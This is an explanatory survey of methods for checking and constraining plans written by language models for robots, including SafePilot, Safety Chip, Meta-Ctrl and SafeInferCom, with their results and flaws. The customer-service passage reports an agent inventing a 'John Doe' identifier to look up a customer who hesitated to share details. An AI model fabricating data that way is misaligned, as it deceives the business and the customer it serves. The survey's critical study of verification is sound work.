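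Xu and colleagues also ran this task on a real robot arm with six degrees of freedom. They entered the initial and goal states themselves, and the arm carried out the verified plan. They do not report how often the arm succeeded.

### The 2023 predecessor

SafePilot's loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a program and a verifier looks for a case where the program fails. The learner must then propose one that also handles that case. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, used an LLM as the learner and Z3 as the verifier.

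Using an LLM as the learner weakens the method. In the original version the learner is usually a solver, which cannot propose anything that an earlier counterexample rules out, so every round leaves fewer candidates. An LLM gets the counterexample in its prompt but can still repeat the mistake. More rounds therefore don't guarantee progress, and this applies to SafePilot too.

Jha and colleagues used the same six-block problem. The first four steps of their LLM's first plan were valid, but the fifth was to pick up block 2 from the table, and block 2 was on block 3. The next prompt included these five steps and a statement that any plan starting with them was incorrect. The LLM's next plan passed and also had twelve steps.

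SafePilot's feedback also includes the rule that the plan broke. To test whether this helps, Xu and colleagues compared SafePilot with a version that reports only that the plan is invalid, which they describe as similar to the 2023 method. However, Jha and colleagues describe two kinds of feedback, and the stronger kind, the list of opening steps, already shows where the plan goes wrong. Xu and colleagues compared SafePilot only with the weaker kind, so their test can't show that naming the rule adds anything to pointing out the faulty step.

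The 2023 paper also shows why an expert needs to review the formulas. GPT-4 translated the rules for each action into Z3 code, and the printed "put down" rule contains the condition

∀x (x ≠ b ∧ nothing changes for x)

where b is the block that the arm puts down. The "∧" should be "→". As printed, the formula says that every block is different from b, which is false for b itself. No action can satisfy it, so a checker using it would reject every plan with a "put down" step. The printed "pick up" rule is impossible too, because it requires that no block enters or leaves the hand. Jha and colleagues report verified plans that contain both actions, so they presumably ran corrected versions.

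The printed "stack" rule is too permissive. When the arm stacks block 1 on block 2, the rule allows block 6 to appear on block 2 at the same moment. A solver looking for any sequence of states that reaches the goal could then treat "block 6 on block 2" as achieved, although the arm never touched block 6. The mistake is in the researchers' English description, which GPT-4 translated faithfully, so a reviewer who only compares the formula with the English would miss it.

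### Judging the difficulty of a task

SafePilot adds a way of handling tasks that are too hard for the LLM to plan in one go. It first estimates the difficulty from the LLM's own confidence. An LLM generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. SafePilot averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

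Here m is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. If the score is below a threshold the user sets, SafePilot splits the task.

An average like this can stay high even when a crucial choice has a low probability, because most tokens in a plan follow a fixed format and are easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens. The token that names the first block to move has a probability of 0.3, and the other 29 each have a probability of 0.99. The score is still 0.967. An LLM can also assign high probabilities to a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues do not report how well the score predicts failure.

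SafePilot's test also needs token probabilities, which providers do not return for some newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own planning system with an older method that needs the same kind of data. The older method worked with GPT-4o but, for lack of token probabilities, not with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or later models. SafePilot's test would still work with an open-weight model run on the user's own computer.

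The additive heuristic from classical planning estimates a problem's difficulty without using the LLM. It assumes that actions never make anything false, so a block that has been cleared once stays clear. It counts the actions needed for each part of the goal and adds up the counts. In the six-block problem, putting block 1 on block 2 takes three actions (unstack 4, unstack 1, stack 1). Putting block 5 on block 3 also takes three, and putting block 6 on block 4 takes four. The total of ten equals the length of the shortest plan only because two errors cancel out. The heuristic counts the removal of blocks 4 and 1 twice and leaves out two "put down" actions.

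Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this heuristic on three kinds of problems with shortest plans of up to twelve steps. Its ranking of the problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by shortest plan. But plan length is only part of what makes a problem hard for an LLM. When they replaced the meaningful names in Blocksworld with uninformative ones, the LLM's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the shortest plans were the same. They conclude that a system choosing between an LLM and a conventional planner needs to be calibrated on that LLM's results. Xu and colleagues were therefore right to look for a measure that depends on the model, even if average token probability is a weak one.

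### Splitting the goal and backtracking

If a task seems too hard, SafePilot splits its goal at the word "and". The six-block goal, for example, would become three sub-tasks, although Xu and colleagues considered that problem easy enough to solve without splitting. The LLM plans the first sub-task from the initial state and each later one from the state in which the previous plan ends. SafePilot then joins the plans.

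The order of the sub-tasks can determine whether the joined plan reaches the goal. Suppose the LLM starts with "block 1 on block 2". The quickest way is to put block 4 on the table and move block 1 onto block 2, which is still on block 3. The next sub-task is "block 5 on block 3", so the arm first has to remove blocks 1 and 2. After the last sub-task, "block 6 on block 4", the joined plan has twelve steps. Every step is possible, but the plan leaves block 1 on the table, so the goal is not met. If the LLM starts with "block 5 on block 3" instead, the shortest plans for the three sub-tasks join into a correct plan with ten steps.

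If the joined plan fails the check or the sub-tasks interfere with each other, SafePilot shows the LLM the sub-tasks and their plans as worked examples. The LLM then tries to write a plan for the whole task. SafePilot does not search for a better order for the sub-tasks.

A sub-task can also fail because an earlier plan left the blocks in an awkward position. SafePilot handles this by backtracking (Algorithm 1). It saves the state in which each completed sub-task began and counts how often each sub-task has failed from each starting state. After three failures from the same state, it returns to the previous sub-task, discards its plan and asks for another. If there is no earlier sub-task, the whole planning process fails. With 20 plans per attempt and three attempts, the LLM can write 60 plans for one undivided sub-task before SafePilot backtracks.

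As printed, the algorithm may never stop. Suppose sub-task 2 has failed three times and SafePilot returns to sub-task 1. If the LLM writes the same plan for sub-task 1 again, SafePilot reaches the same state, where sub-task 2 has already failed three times, and goes back again. The algorithm doesn't count these returns, and it resets sub-task 1's failure count to zero after every success. The paper's text mentions a limit on repetitions, so the program may have one. Counting each return as a failure of the earlier sub-task, without the reset, would solve the problem.

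### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 random Blocksworld problems, ten each with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 blocks. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo and compared four versions.

| Version | Attempts | Feedback after a failure | Splits hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | None | No |
| Planner without reasons | Up to 20 | "Invalid" only | No |
| Planner with reasons | Up to 20 | Faulty step and broken rule | No |
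| SafePilot | Up to 20 per sub-task attempt | Faulty step and broken rule | Yes |

The paper reports the results only as bar charts, but the ranking is clear. SafePilot solved the most problems, followed by the planner with reasons and then the planner without reasons. The one-shot version solved very few problems, and almost none of the larger ones. SafePilot's success rate also fell noticeably as the number of blocks grew. Xu and colleagues point out that splitting a problem simplifies the goal but doesn't reduce the number of blocks the LLM has to track. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

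They also ran SafePilot with limits of 10, 20 and 30 attempts. Higher limits led to more solved problems, especially with many blocks.

More attempts would raise the chance of success even if the feedback had no effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 88% for p = 0.1. The one-shot version's poor result is therefore weak evidence for the value of feedback. The comparison between the two planners is better evidence that specific feedback helps, because both have 20 attempts and only the feedback differs.

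The evidence for splitting is weaker. SafePilot can use up to 20 plans for each attempt at each sub-task, while the planner with reasons has 20 in total. Some of SafePilot's advantage may come from the extra plans, and a fair test would give both versions the same number of plans. With only ten problems of each size, a difference of one or two problems could also be due to chance.

The second experiment used only GPT-4o and 50 navigation problems like the road map, ten each with 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cities. The plans had to satisfy a rule about the order of visits as well as the road rule. SafePilot again solved clearly more problems than the other three versions, so the loop worked with both kinds of specification.

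### What current models can do without help

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo were already old when the paper came out, and newer models plan much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new PDDL problems from eight domains. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a standard program called VAL checked the plans. The researchers also replaced all names with random strings to see how much the models relied on familiar words.

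| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems in this test than Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, but Gemini needed far more computing power. Gemini solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. These problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, so SafePilot's largest problems, with 13 blocks, would be among the smallest.

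In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for the point at which Gemini 3 Pro fails. One series of problems started at 50 blocks, and the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks in the goal increased together. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 33 problems, each with the shortest possible plan. It solved all but one of the problems that needed up to 536 steps, and none that needed more. The researchers had arranged the blocks so that each tower could be cleared separately, which makes these problems easier to break down than their size suggests.

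Five of the 17 failed plans were exactly as long as the shortest correct plan. A person skimming a 540-step plan would be unlikely to notice an error, but a checker can go through it step by step.

Results also vary between models. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four types of problems from PlanBench, an older benchmark. Without help, GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of each type, and Gemini 3 Flash between 97% and 99%. Another LLM graded these answers, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers again, the scores differed by up to 10 percentage points. This difference is too small to explain the gap between the models, but it is a good reason to grade with a program such as VAL instead.

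Two further studies suggest where the remaining errors are. On *PlanningBench* (2026), which tests planning under many constraints and does not use PDDL, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 92 out of 100 for the average share of constraints met, but only 63 when every constraint in a task had to be met. The second score is more relevant to a machine that must obey all its safety rules. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning improved the models' judgement of single steps, such as whether an action is possible, but hardly improved their judgement of whether a goal can be reached.

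These results weaken the case for some parts of SafePilot. A current model may solve a 13-block problem on its first attempt, so splitting and backtracking are probably unnecessary at that size. The experiments with GPT-4o also can't show how much feedback would help a model that makes fewer and different mistakes. A better model mainly reduces the number of retries. The check is still necessary, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, almost a third.

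They also raise the question of whether an LLM should write the plan at all. SafePilot's user already supplies the objects, the initial state and the goal, and the expert approves formulas for the actions. A conventional planner needs almost nothing else, and would solve the six-block problem almost instantly. La Malfa and colleagues use the LLM to translate the task from English into PDDL and let a conventional planner find the plan. With this method, GPT-5.4's success rate on the four PlanBench types rose to between 90% and 100%. The LLM can still mistranslate the task, and the planner will then find a plan that is correct only for the mistranslated version.

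### What the guarantee covers

Any plan that SafePilot returns satisfies the formulas the expert approved and reaches the goal in the user's description of the world, provided that Z3, Spot and the code connecting them work correctly. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the LLM, so it is the same for GPT-3.5-turbo as for a current model.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SafePilot is not guaranteed to return a plan. When the attempts run out, it reports a failure, and the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the LLM didn't find a solution. A conventional planner that searches every possibility can prove that a small problem has no solution. A missing plan is merely inconvenient for a robot arm at a table, but a drone that needs a new plan in flight must have something safe to do in the meantime, and SafePilot does not provide it.

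The six links between an instruction and its measured result show how far SafePilot's "end-to-end assurance" reaches.

| Link | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The user, who writes the goal in a fixed format |
| Formula | A human expert |
| Model of the world | Nobody; the user enters the initial state |
| Plan | Z3 and Spot |
| Motion | Nothing |
| Measured result | Nothing |

Software checks only one of the six links. The term "end-to-end" is accurate only if the ends are a formatted task and a list of symbolic actions. The paper's introduction warns that a robot following an LLM's plan could hit an obstacle or miss a deadline. Whether either happens depends on the robot's path and speed, which the plans in these experiments do not describe.

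In the six-block example, the arm could place block 6 slightly off centre at step 6, so that it falls off block 4. SafePilot would have finished checking the plan by then and has no sensor data, so it would not detect the fall. The arm would carry out the remaining six steps, and block 6 would end up on the table even though the plan had been verified.

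## Safety Chip and Meta-Ctrl: enforcing rules while the plan is written

SafePilot lets the LLM finish a faulty plan and then makes it start again from the first step. Researchers have also tried applying the rules while the LLM is still writing, so that a forbidden action never enters the plan. They have done this between actions, between tokens, and in the middle of a model's reasoning.

### Safety Chip

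In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) at Brown University described an early system of this kind, which places an automaton between an LLM and a robot. An expert writes each safety rule in English, an LLM translates it into LTL, and the expert checks the formula. A program then joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into one automaton.

The planning LLM proposes one action at a time. A monitor works out which propositions the action would make true or false and moves the automaton accordingly. The monitor accepts the action if every change is legal and a path still leads from the automaton's new state to an accepting state. To end the plan, the LLM writes "DONE", which the monitor accepts only if the automaton is in an accepting state. This test covers rules that no single action breaks, such as "if you open the fridge, close it later", because a plan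 that opens the fridge can't end until the robot has closed it.

If its prompt stayed the same after a blocked action, the LLM would probably propose that action again, so Safety Chip adds an explanation to the prompt. A separate LLM call writes the explanation from the rules, the blocked action and the propositions that the action would have changed. Only the automaton decides what to block, so a wrong explanation can waste attempts but can't let a forbidden action through.

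In one example, a robot has to move a book from a bedside table to a bookshelf under ten rules. The LLM first proposed walking to the bedside table, which broke the rule "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", so it added a detour to the bookshelf. Later it tried to grab the book, but the coffee machine had to be on first. Once the book was on the shelf, the LLM tried to end the plan. The monitor rejected this because the robot now had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. It rejected a second attempt because the robot had been in the hallway and so had to visit a statue. The hallway was never a destination in the plan, but the monitor also checks the places the robot passes through.

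### Results in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip with GPT-4 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They used 20 tasks with five rules each and applied one to five rules at a time. In one set of tests, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot entered four rooms and how often it entered them. In the other, they also concerned objects. "Success" means that the robot reached the goal, and "safety" means that it broke no rule.

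| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| LLM with the rules in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| LLM with more exact English from experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not reviewed | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas reviewed | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

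The table doesn't show how many runs were both successful and safe, but its figures limit what that share could be. With reviewed formulas, at least 98% of runs were both. For the LLM without the rules, at most 38% were both for rooms and 30% for objects. Blocking actions therefore greatly increased the share of tasks that the robot completed within the rules. Without expert review, mistranslated rules led the robot to break more rules and complete fewer tasks.

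Planning was easy in this test. Each prompt contained a solved example with the exact actions for the same goal, every task could be completed without breaking its rules, and the monitor read the state of each object from the simulator. The test used a GPT-4 model from June 2023, and a current model would probably follow written rules more often.

In the robot trial, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot performed two tasks, each with up to ten rules, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. Safety Chip had a success rate of 98% and a safety rate of 100%. The LLM with the rules in English also succeeded 98% of the time, but its safety rate was 34%, and fell to zero when there were more than five rules. A third system, in which the LLM writes a Python program for the robot, had a success rate of 53% and a safety rate of 55%. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, Safety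 Chip stopped without breaking a rule, while the other two systems tried to complete the task anyway. Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so the 100% safety rate applies to the planned actions.

### Legal steps into a dead end

A planner can obey the rules at every step and still make the goal unreachable. This can happen on the road map from the earlier sections, D-E-A-B-F-G with C on a side road from B. The driver starts in A and must visit C and D before going to G. An added rule lets the driver enter B at most twice, similar to a rule in the Spot trial that allowed three visits to the hallway. The nine-leg route A-E-D-E-A-B-C-B-F-G still works.

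Suppose the LLM's first action is to drive from A to B. The road exists and the action breaks no rule, but the driver can no longer complete the task. This is because the driver still has to visit C and D, and each detour ends with another arrival in B, making three in total.

Safety Chip's test would accept this first action. The automaton contains the rules but not the roads, so it still has a path to an accepting state, in which the driver goes straight from B to C, then to D and G. The monitor intervenes only when the driver has visited C and D, is back in A and tries to enter B for the third time. By then the automaton is already in an accepting state, because the driver has satisfied every rule so far. If the LLM now writes "DONE", the monitor accepts a plan that never reaches G.

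A plan that leaves the automaton in an accepting state satisfies the formulas, but whether it reaches the goal depends on the world. To rule out dead ends, a checker has to confirm that a single continuation both satisfies the formulas and reaches the goal, using only actions the world allows. It could do so by searching the pairs of world state and automaton state described earlier, and it would then block the first drive to B. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes a robot planner that tracks automata in this way during its search. A plan counts as a solution only if it breaks no constraint and leaves each automaton in an accepting state.

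Control engineers already check what a motion could lead to. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts their methods with the usual checks on LLM output, which judge each step separately. In reachability analysis, a program works out which states could follow from an action and intervenes if a violation becomes possible, even when the action looks harmless.

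How much a dead end matters depends on when the robot acts. If the LLM writes the whole plan first, it only has to discard some text and try again. If the robot carries out each action as soon as the monitor accepts it, the robot itself gets stuck. It can undo some mistakes, such as opening a fridge, but not others, such as cutting a loaf of bread.

### Weighting each token by what can still follow

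Constrained decoding changes an LLM's next-token probabilities before the system chooses a token. The simplest version is a mask, which sets the probability of any token that would break a grammar to zero. The mask guarantees that the plan is well formed, but the plan can still include an impossible step, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher.

In August 2026, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, combined constrained decoding with a look ahead to the end of the plan. Let α stand for "the finished plan satisfies all the constraints", and let x₁, …, xₜ be the tokens up to position t. The new probability of token xₜ is

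p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(α | x₁ … xₜ)

The sign ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. The first factor is the probability the LLM itself assigns to xₜ. The second is the probability that the finished plan will satisfy the constraints if xₜ comes next.

Treat each city on the road map as one token. Suppose that the LLM, starting in A, gives B a probability of 80% and E a probability of 20%. Suppose also that, without the limit on visits to B, 5% of its continuations after B would satisfy the constraints, and 60% of those after E. Multiplying gives 4% for B and 12% for E, which rescale to 25% and 75%. With the limit, no continuation after B can satisfy the constraints, so B's probability falls to zero and the system has to choose E.

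The second factor is hard to compute because an LLM has far too many possible continuations to add up. Like Ctrl-G, the older method it builds on, Meta-Ctrl replaces the LLM in this calculation with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has a fixed number of hidden states, here 128. At each step it moves to a new hidden state with a fixed probability and then produces a symbol with a probability that depends only on that state. The researchers trained the HMM on plans the LLM had written without constraints, so it roughly imitates the LLM.

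Because the HMM and the automaton both have finitely many states, a program can calculate the probability exactly for the HMM by working backwards from the end of the plan. Let Vₖ(h, q) be the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state when k symbols remain, the HMM is in hidden state h and the automaton is in state q. Then

V₀(h, q) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ(h, q) = Σ P(h′ | h) · P(a | h′) · Vₖ₋₁(h′, δ(q, a))

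where the sum runs over every next hidden state h′ and every symbol a, and δ is the automaton's transition function. If no continuation leads to an accepting state, every term is zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the HMM imitates the LLM. A poor imitation only affects which of the valid plans the LLM writes.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) applies a similar idea to motion. A learned controller proposes several short stretches of movement, and the system picks the one it predicts will make the most progress towards an accepting state.

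### Splitting syntax from actions

A plan's text must have the right format, with known action names and objects, and its actions must be possible and reach the goal. A single automaton for both sets of constraints would need a state for every combination of a position in the text and a situation in the household. For a typical VirtualHome task, Yidou-Weng and colleagues put this at 350 million states, and the backward calculation would take 107 terabytes of memory.

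They use two automata instead. The first reads tokens and checks the format. The second reads whole actions, so that the tokens spelling out "grab the plate" become the single symbol GRAB(plate). The two together have about 57,000 states, and the calculation needs 1.6 gigabytes. The probability that the finished plan will satisfy all the constraints becomes

p(α | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) · p(format | text, a) · p(rules | earlier actions, a)

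where a ranges over the actions that the LLM might currently be writing. The first term connects the levels by estimating which action the unfinished text will turn into. The split loses nothing as long as each sequence of actions has exactly one spelling in tokens, and the first automaton enforces this.

The second automaton also avoids the dead-end problem, because it contains a model of the world. Its state records where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are open or switched on, and which parts of the goal it has achieved. The LLM can end the plan only in an accepting state, which means that the plan has reached the goal in this model. On the road map, such an automaton would include the roads and rule out the first drive to B.

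### Plans that run and plans that succeed

The researchers tested Meta-Ctrl with small open-weight models on three sets of simulated household tasks. The table gives the share of plans that ran to the end and the share that reached the goal.

| Tasks | LLM | Ran: alone | Ran: with Meta-Ctrl | Reached goal: alone | Reached goal: with Meta-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAH-NL (100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 100% | 0% | 47% |
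| VirtualHome (342) | Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 97.7% | 21.3% | 90.4% |
| BEHAVIOR (100) | Llama 3 8B | 16% | 89% | 10% | 34% |
| BEHAVIOR (100) | gpt-oss-20B | 51% | 90% | 40% | 40% |

On WAH-NL, enforcing only the format left both figures unchanged, so the difference came from the rules about actions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also compare Meta-Ctrl's share of subgoals achieved, 70.5%, with a published 34.2% for GPT-4. This comparison is weak because Meta-Ctrl received the goals in symbolic form, while GPT-4 received instructions in ordinary language and was tested in a different simulator.

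The BEHAVIOR results show most clearly that a plan can run without achieving its goal. With gpt-oss-20B, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of plans that ran from 51% to 90%, but the total number of tasks that reached their goal did not increase. Without Meta-Ctrl, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote plans that ran in 89% of tasks and reached the goal in 84%.

The researchers attribute the gap to missing information. VirtualHome's prompts list the properties of each object, such as whether the robot can open it or plug it in. From these prompts alone, the automaton can encode 82% of the preconditions in the benchmark's reference plans. BEHAVIOR's prompts omit such properties, and the figure is 24%. The researchers filled in some of the missing information from BEHAVIOR's public catalogue of objects and a few general rules. Reaching an accepting state therefore means reaching the goal only in an incomplete model,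 and plans that did so often failed to reach the goal in the simulator.

Some of the added rules were too strict. One forbids opening buckets and baskets because they have no lid, although BEHAVIOR's reference plans include opening them. In 17 of the 100 tasks, the automaton rejected the reference plan. When Meta-Ctrl finds that no valid plan exists, it enforces only the format. This fallback can account for at most 17 of Llama's 66 failures, so at least 49 happened with all the rules enforced.

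The fallback is harmless in a benchmark, where a bad plan only lowers the score, but on a real machine it would remove the guarantee exactly when the checker has found a conflict between the task and the rules. Reporting a failure, as SafePilot does, would be safer.

### Where the improvement comes from

In a comparison of the method's parts on VirtualHome, a plain search through the action automaton, without an LLM, reached the goal in 83.8% of tasks. When the LLM could choose freely among the actions that kept an accepting state within reach, it succeeded in 81.7%. This yes-or-no test is enough to avoid dead ends, but weighting the actions by probability raised the success rate to about 90%.

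Training the HMM contributed almost nothing to this. An untrained HMM with equal probabilities scored 90.7%, against 90.4% for the trained one. In about 100 million tokens of sampled plans, Llama never used the actions "sleep" and "plug in", although some tasks require them. An HMM that closely imitates Llama therefore gives these actions almost no probability and steers the plan away from them.

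Most of the improvement thus comes from the automaton, which raises the question of whether the LLM is needed. On VirtualHome, the LLM added about seven percentage points to the search alone. On a second set of BEHAVIOR tasks, which ask for a list of subgoals, the search without an LLM did better than Meta-Ctrl, by 52% to 36%. A conventional planner using the benchmarks' own PDDL models did worse than both methods, at 47.2% on VirtualHome and 13% on the main BEHAVIOR tasks. It solved nearly every problem as the PDDL model described it, but the model didn't match the simulator.

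The researchers also ran three tabletop tasks 20 times each on a real robot arm. All 60 plans satisfied the automaton, and the arm completed the task in 51 runs. Perception errors caused four of the failures, and the arm's movements caused the other five. Llama on its own wrote three valid plans in 60 attempts, and the arm completed two. The automaton's starting state comes from the camera, so if the system detects a closed door as open, a plan that drives the gripper into the door can still satisfy the automaton.

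### Checking during the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before their answer. The SafePilot group found that a correct plan can appear in this reasoning and then get lost. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On a side branch, it prompts the model to write down the plan it has reached so far. VAL, the standard plan checker, tests that plan, and the result determines what happens next.

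| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid | Stop and return this plan |
| Every step is possible, but the goal is not reached | Let the model continue |
| A step breaks a rule | Insert a description of the fault into the reasoning |
| The same fault appears at three checks in a row | Tell the model to rethink its whole approach |

They tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 PDDL problems, 100 from each of five domains. For comparison, they also ran a version that checked only finished plans and gave the model up to three rounds, much as SafePilot does.

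| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback on finished plans | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both combined | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Feedback during reasoning was about as effective as feedback on finished plans, and combining the two worked best. The 14B model solved fewer problems with feedback during reasoning than with feedback on finished plans, but used about a fifth fewer tokens. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 problems.

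Nearly all the lost plans came from Miconic, a domain about lifts carrying passengers. The 32B model failed 32 times there, and 27 of those failures (84.4%) came after it had already found a valid plan. In the other four domains combined, this happened in only two of 54 failures. Stopping at the first valid plan is still worthwhile unless the user also wants a short plan, because VAL has already approved it and further reasoning can only make things worse.

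The plan extracted on the side branch matched the model's reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints, judged against human annotations. A mismatch can lead to misleading feedback, but it can't make an invalid plan pass, because the system returns the same plan that VAL checked. As with SafePilot, that plan is valid only for the task description the checker received. The 32B model took more than two minutes per run on average, with or without SafeInferCom, which is too long for a machine that must react to changes in its surroundings.

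This kind of feedback doesn't change the model, so the model can make the same mistake on the next task. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a checker's verdicts to train small planners. After this training, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters solved 70.5% to 76% of PDDL problems with added safety constraints.

### What blocking costs

A system can stop almost every forbidden action and still complete hardly any tasks safely. The best-known evidence comes from customer-service software, where *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on simulated airline and retail tasks, such as changing a booking. A verifier checked each action against the company's rules before it was carried out and could send it back for revision. The verifier stopped 94.1% of one model's rule-breaking actions in the retail tasks, but in most settings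 the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed within the rules, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed within the rules, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
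| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Blocking can't have caused the low figures, because they were at least as low without the verifier. Blocking didn't raise them much either, and it barely changed the total number of completed tasks. Agents with a verifier used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one.

The most common violation was an invented identifier. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted the lookup. The verifier would probably have approved it too, since its instructions were to approve every search for customer data. The verifier was the same LLM that proposed the actions. Sah and colleagues recommend using a program to check whether an identifier has appeared earlier in the conversation, which would catch this violation.

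Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant finding in research on enforcement, but they also give it their lowest grade for certainty, and nobody has replicated it. Their survey includes a counterexample, Agent-C, which uses constrained decoding to replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful work done from 66.1% to 70.6%.

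We therefore can't infer much about machines from the 5% figure. Safety Chip also blocks single actions, and in its simulated household at least 98% of runs were both successful and safe. Its rules had passed an expert review, a program enforced them, and GPT-4 had a solved example to follow. The finding does apply to machines in one respect, which is that the planner has to find another way to the goal after a block. The small models in the customer-service study usually didn't, and in about 85% of cases they repeated themselves or stalled.

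A safety gate can block robots much of the time. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a gate checked the motion behind each action that an LLM proposed, and it withheld motion in 60.2% of cycles. The rate alone is not enough to tell whether the gate was too strict or the proposals were dangerous. A high rate also doesn't show that a gate works well, because one that blocked all motion would reach 100%.

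## ConformalNL2LTL: how often the formula means what the instruction said

A checker compares a plan with a formula, so its verdict is only as good as the formula. Suppose an engineer writes this rule for a robot arm in a factory cell: "Whenever a person enters the cell, the arm must stand still from 3 to 12 seconds later." In signal temporal logic (STL), the rule is

always (person enters → always[3,12] arm still)

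An LLM could easily write this instead:

always[3,12] (person enters → arm still)

Both formulas contain the same propositions and numbers, but the interval is attached to a different "always" in each. The first formula counts the seconds from the moment the person enters, while the second counts them from the start of the run and so requires nothing after the twelfth second. If a person walks in after a minute and the arm keeps swinging, the run breaks the engineer's rule but satisfies the second formula. A verifier that calculates correctly would still pass it. That can be worse than having no verifier, because the engineer may trust the result and drop another safeguard.

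GPT-5.2 wrote a formula of the second form in a test reported in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Other translations lose part of the requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) includes the rule that only the person who started a call may talk, while the others can only listen. The models' formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

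### How often translations are wrong

The most quoted figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024), which tested how well LLMs translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% in the 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues therefore covers only two models from 2024 on one benchmark.

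Zuo and colleagues checked each translation with a program that turns a problem into a graph of objects and facts. The program adds the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then tests whether the graph matches that of a reference problem. This is much stricter than checking whether a planner finds a plan. But some of the errors had little to do with the meaning of the text. The models kept adding object types, which the benchmark's versions of two domains don't use, and the scores rose a lot when the researchers ignored the added types.

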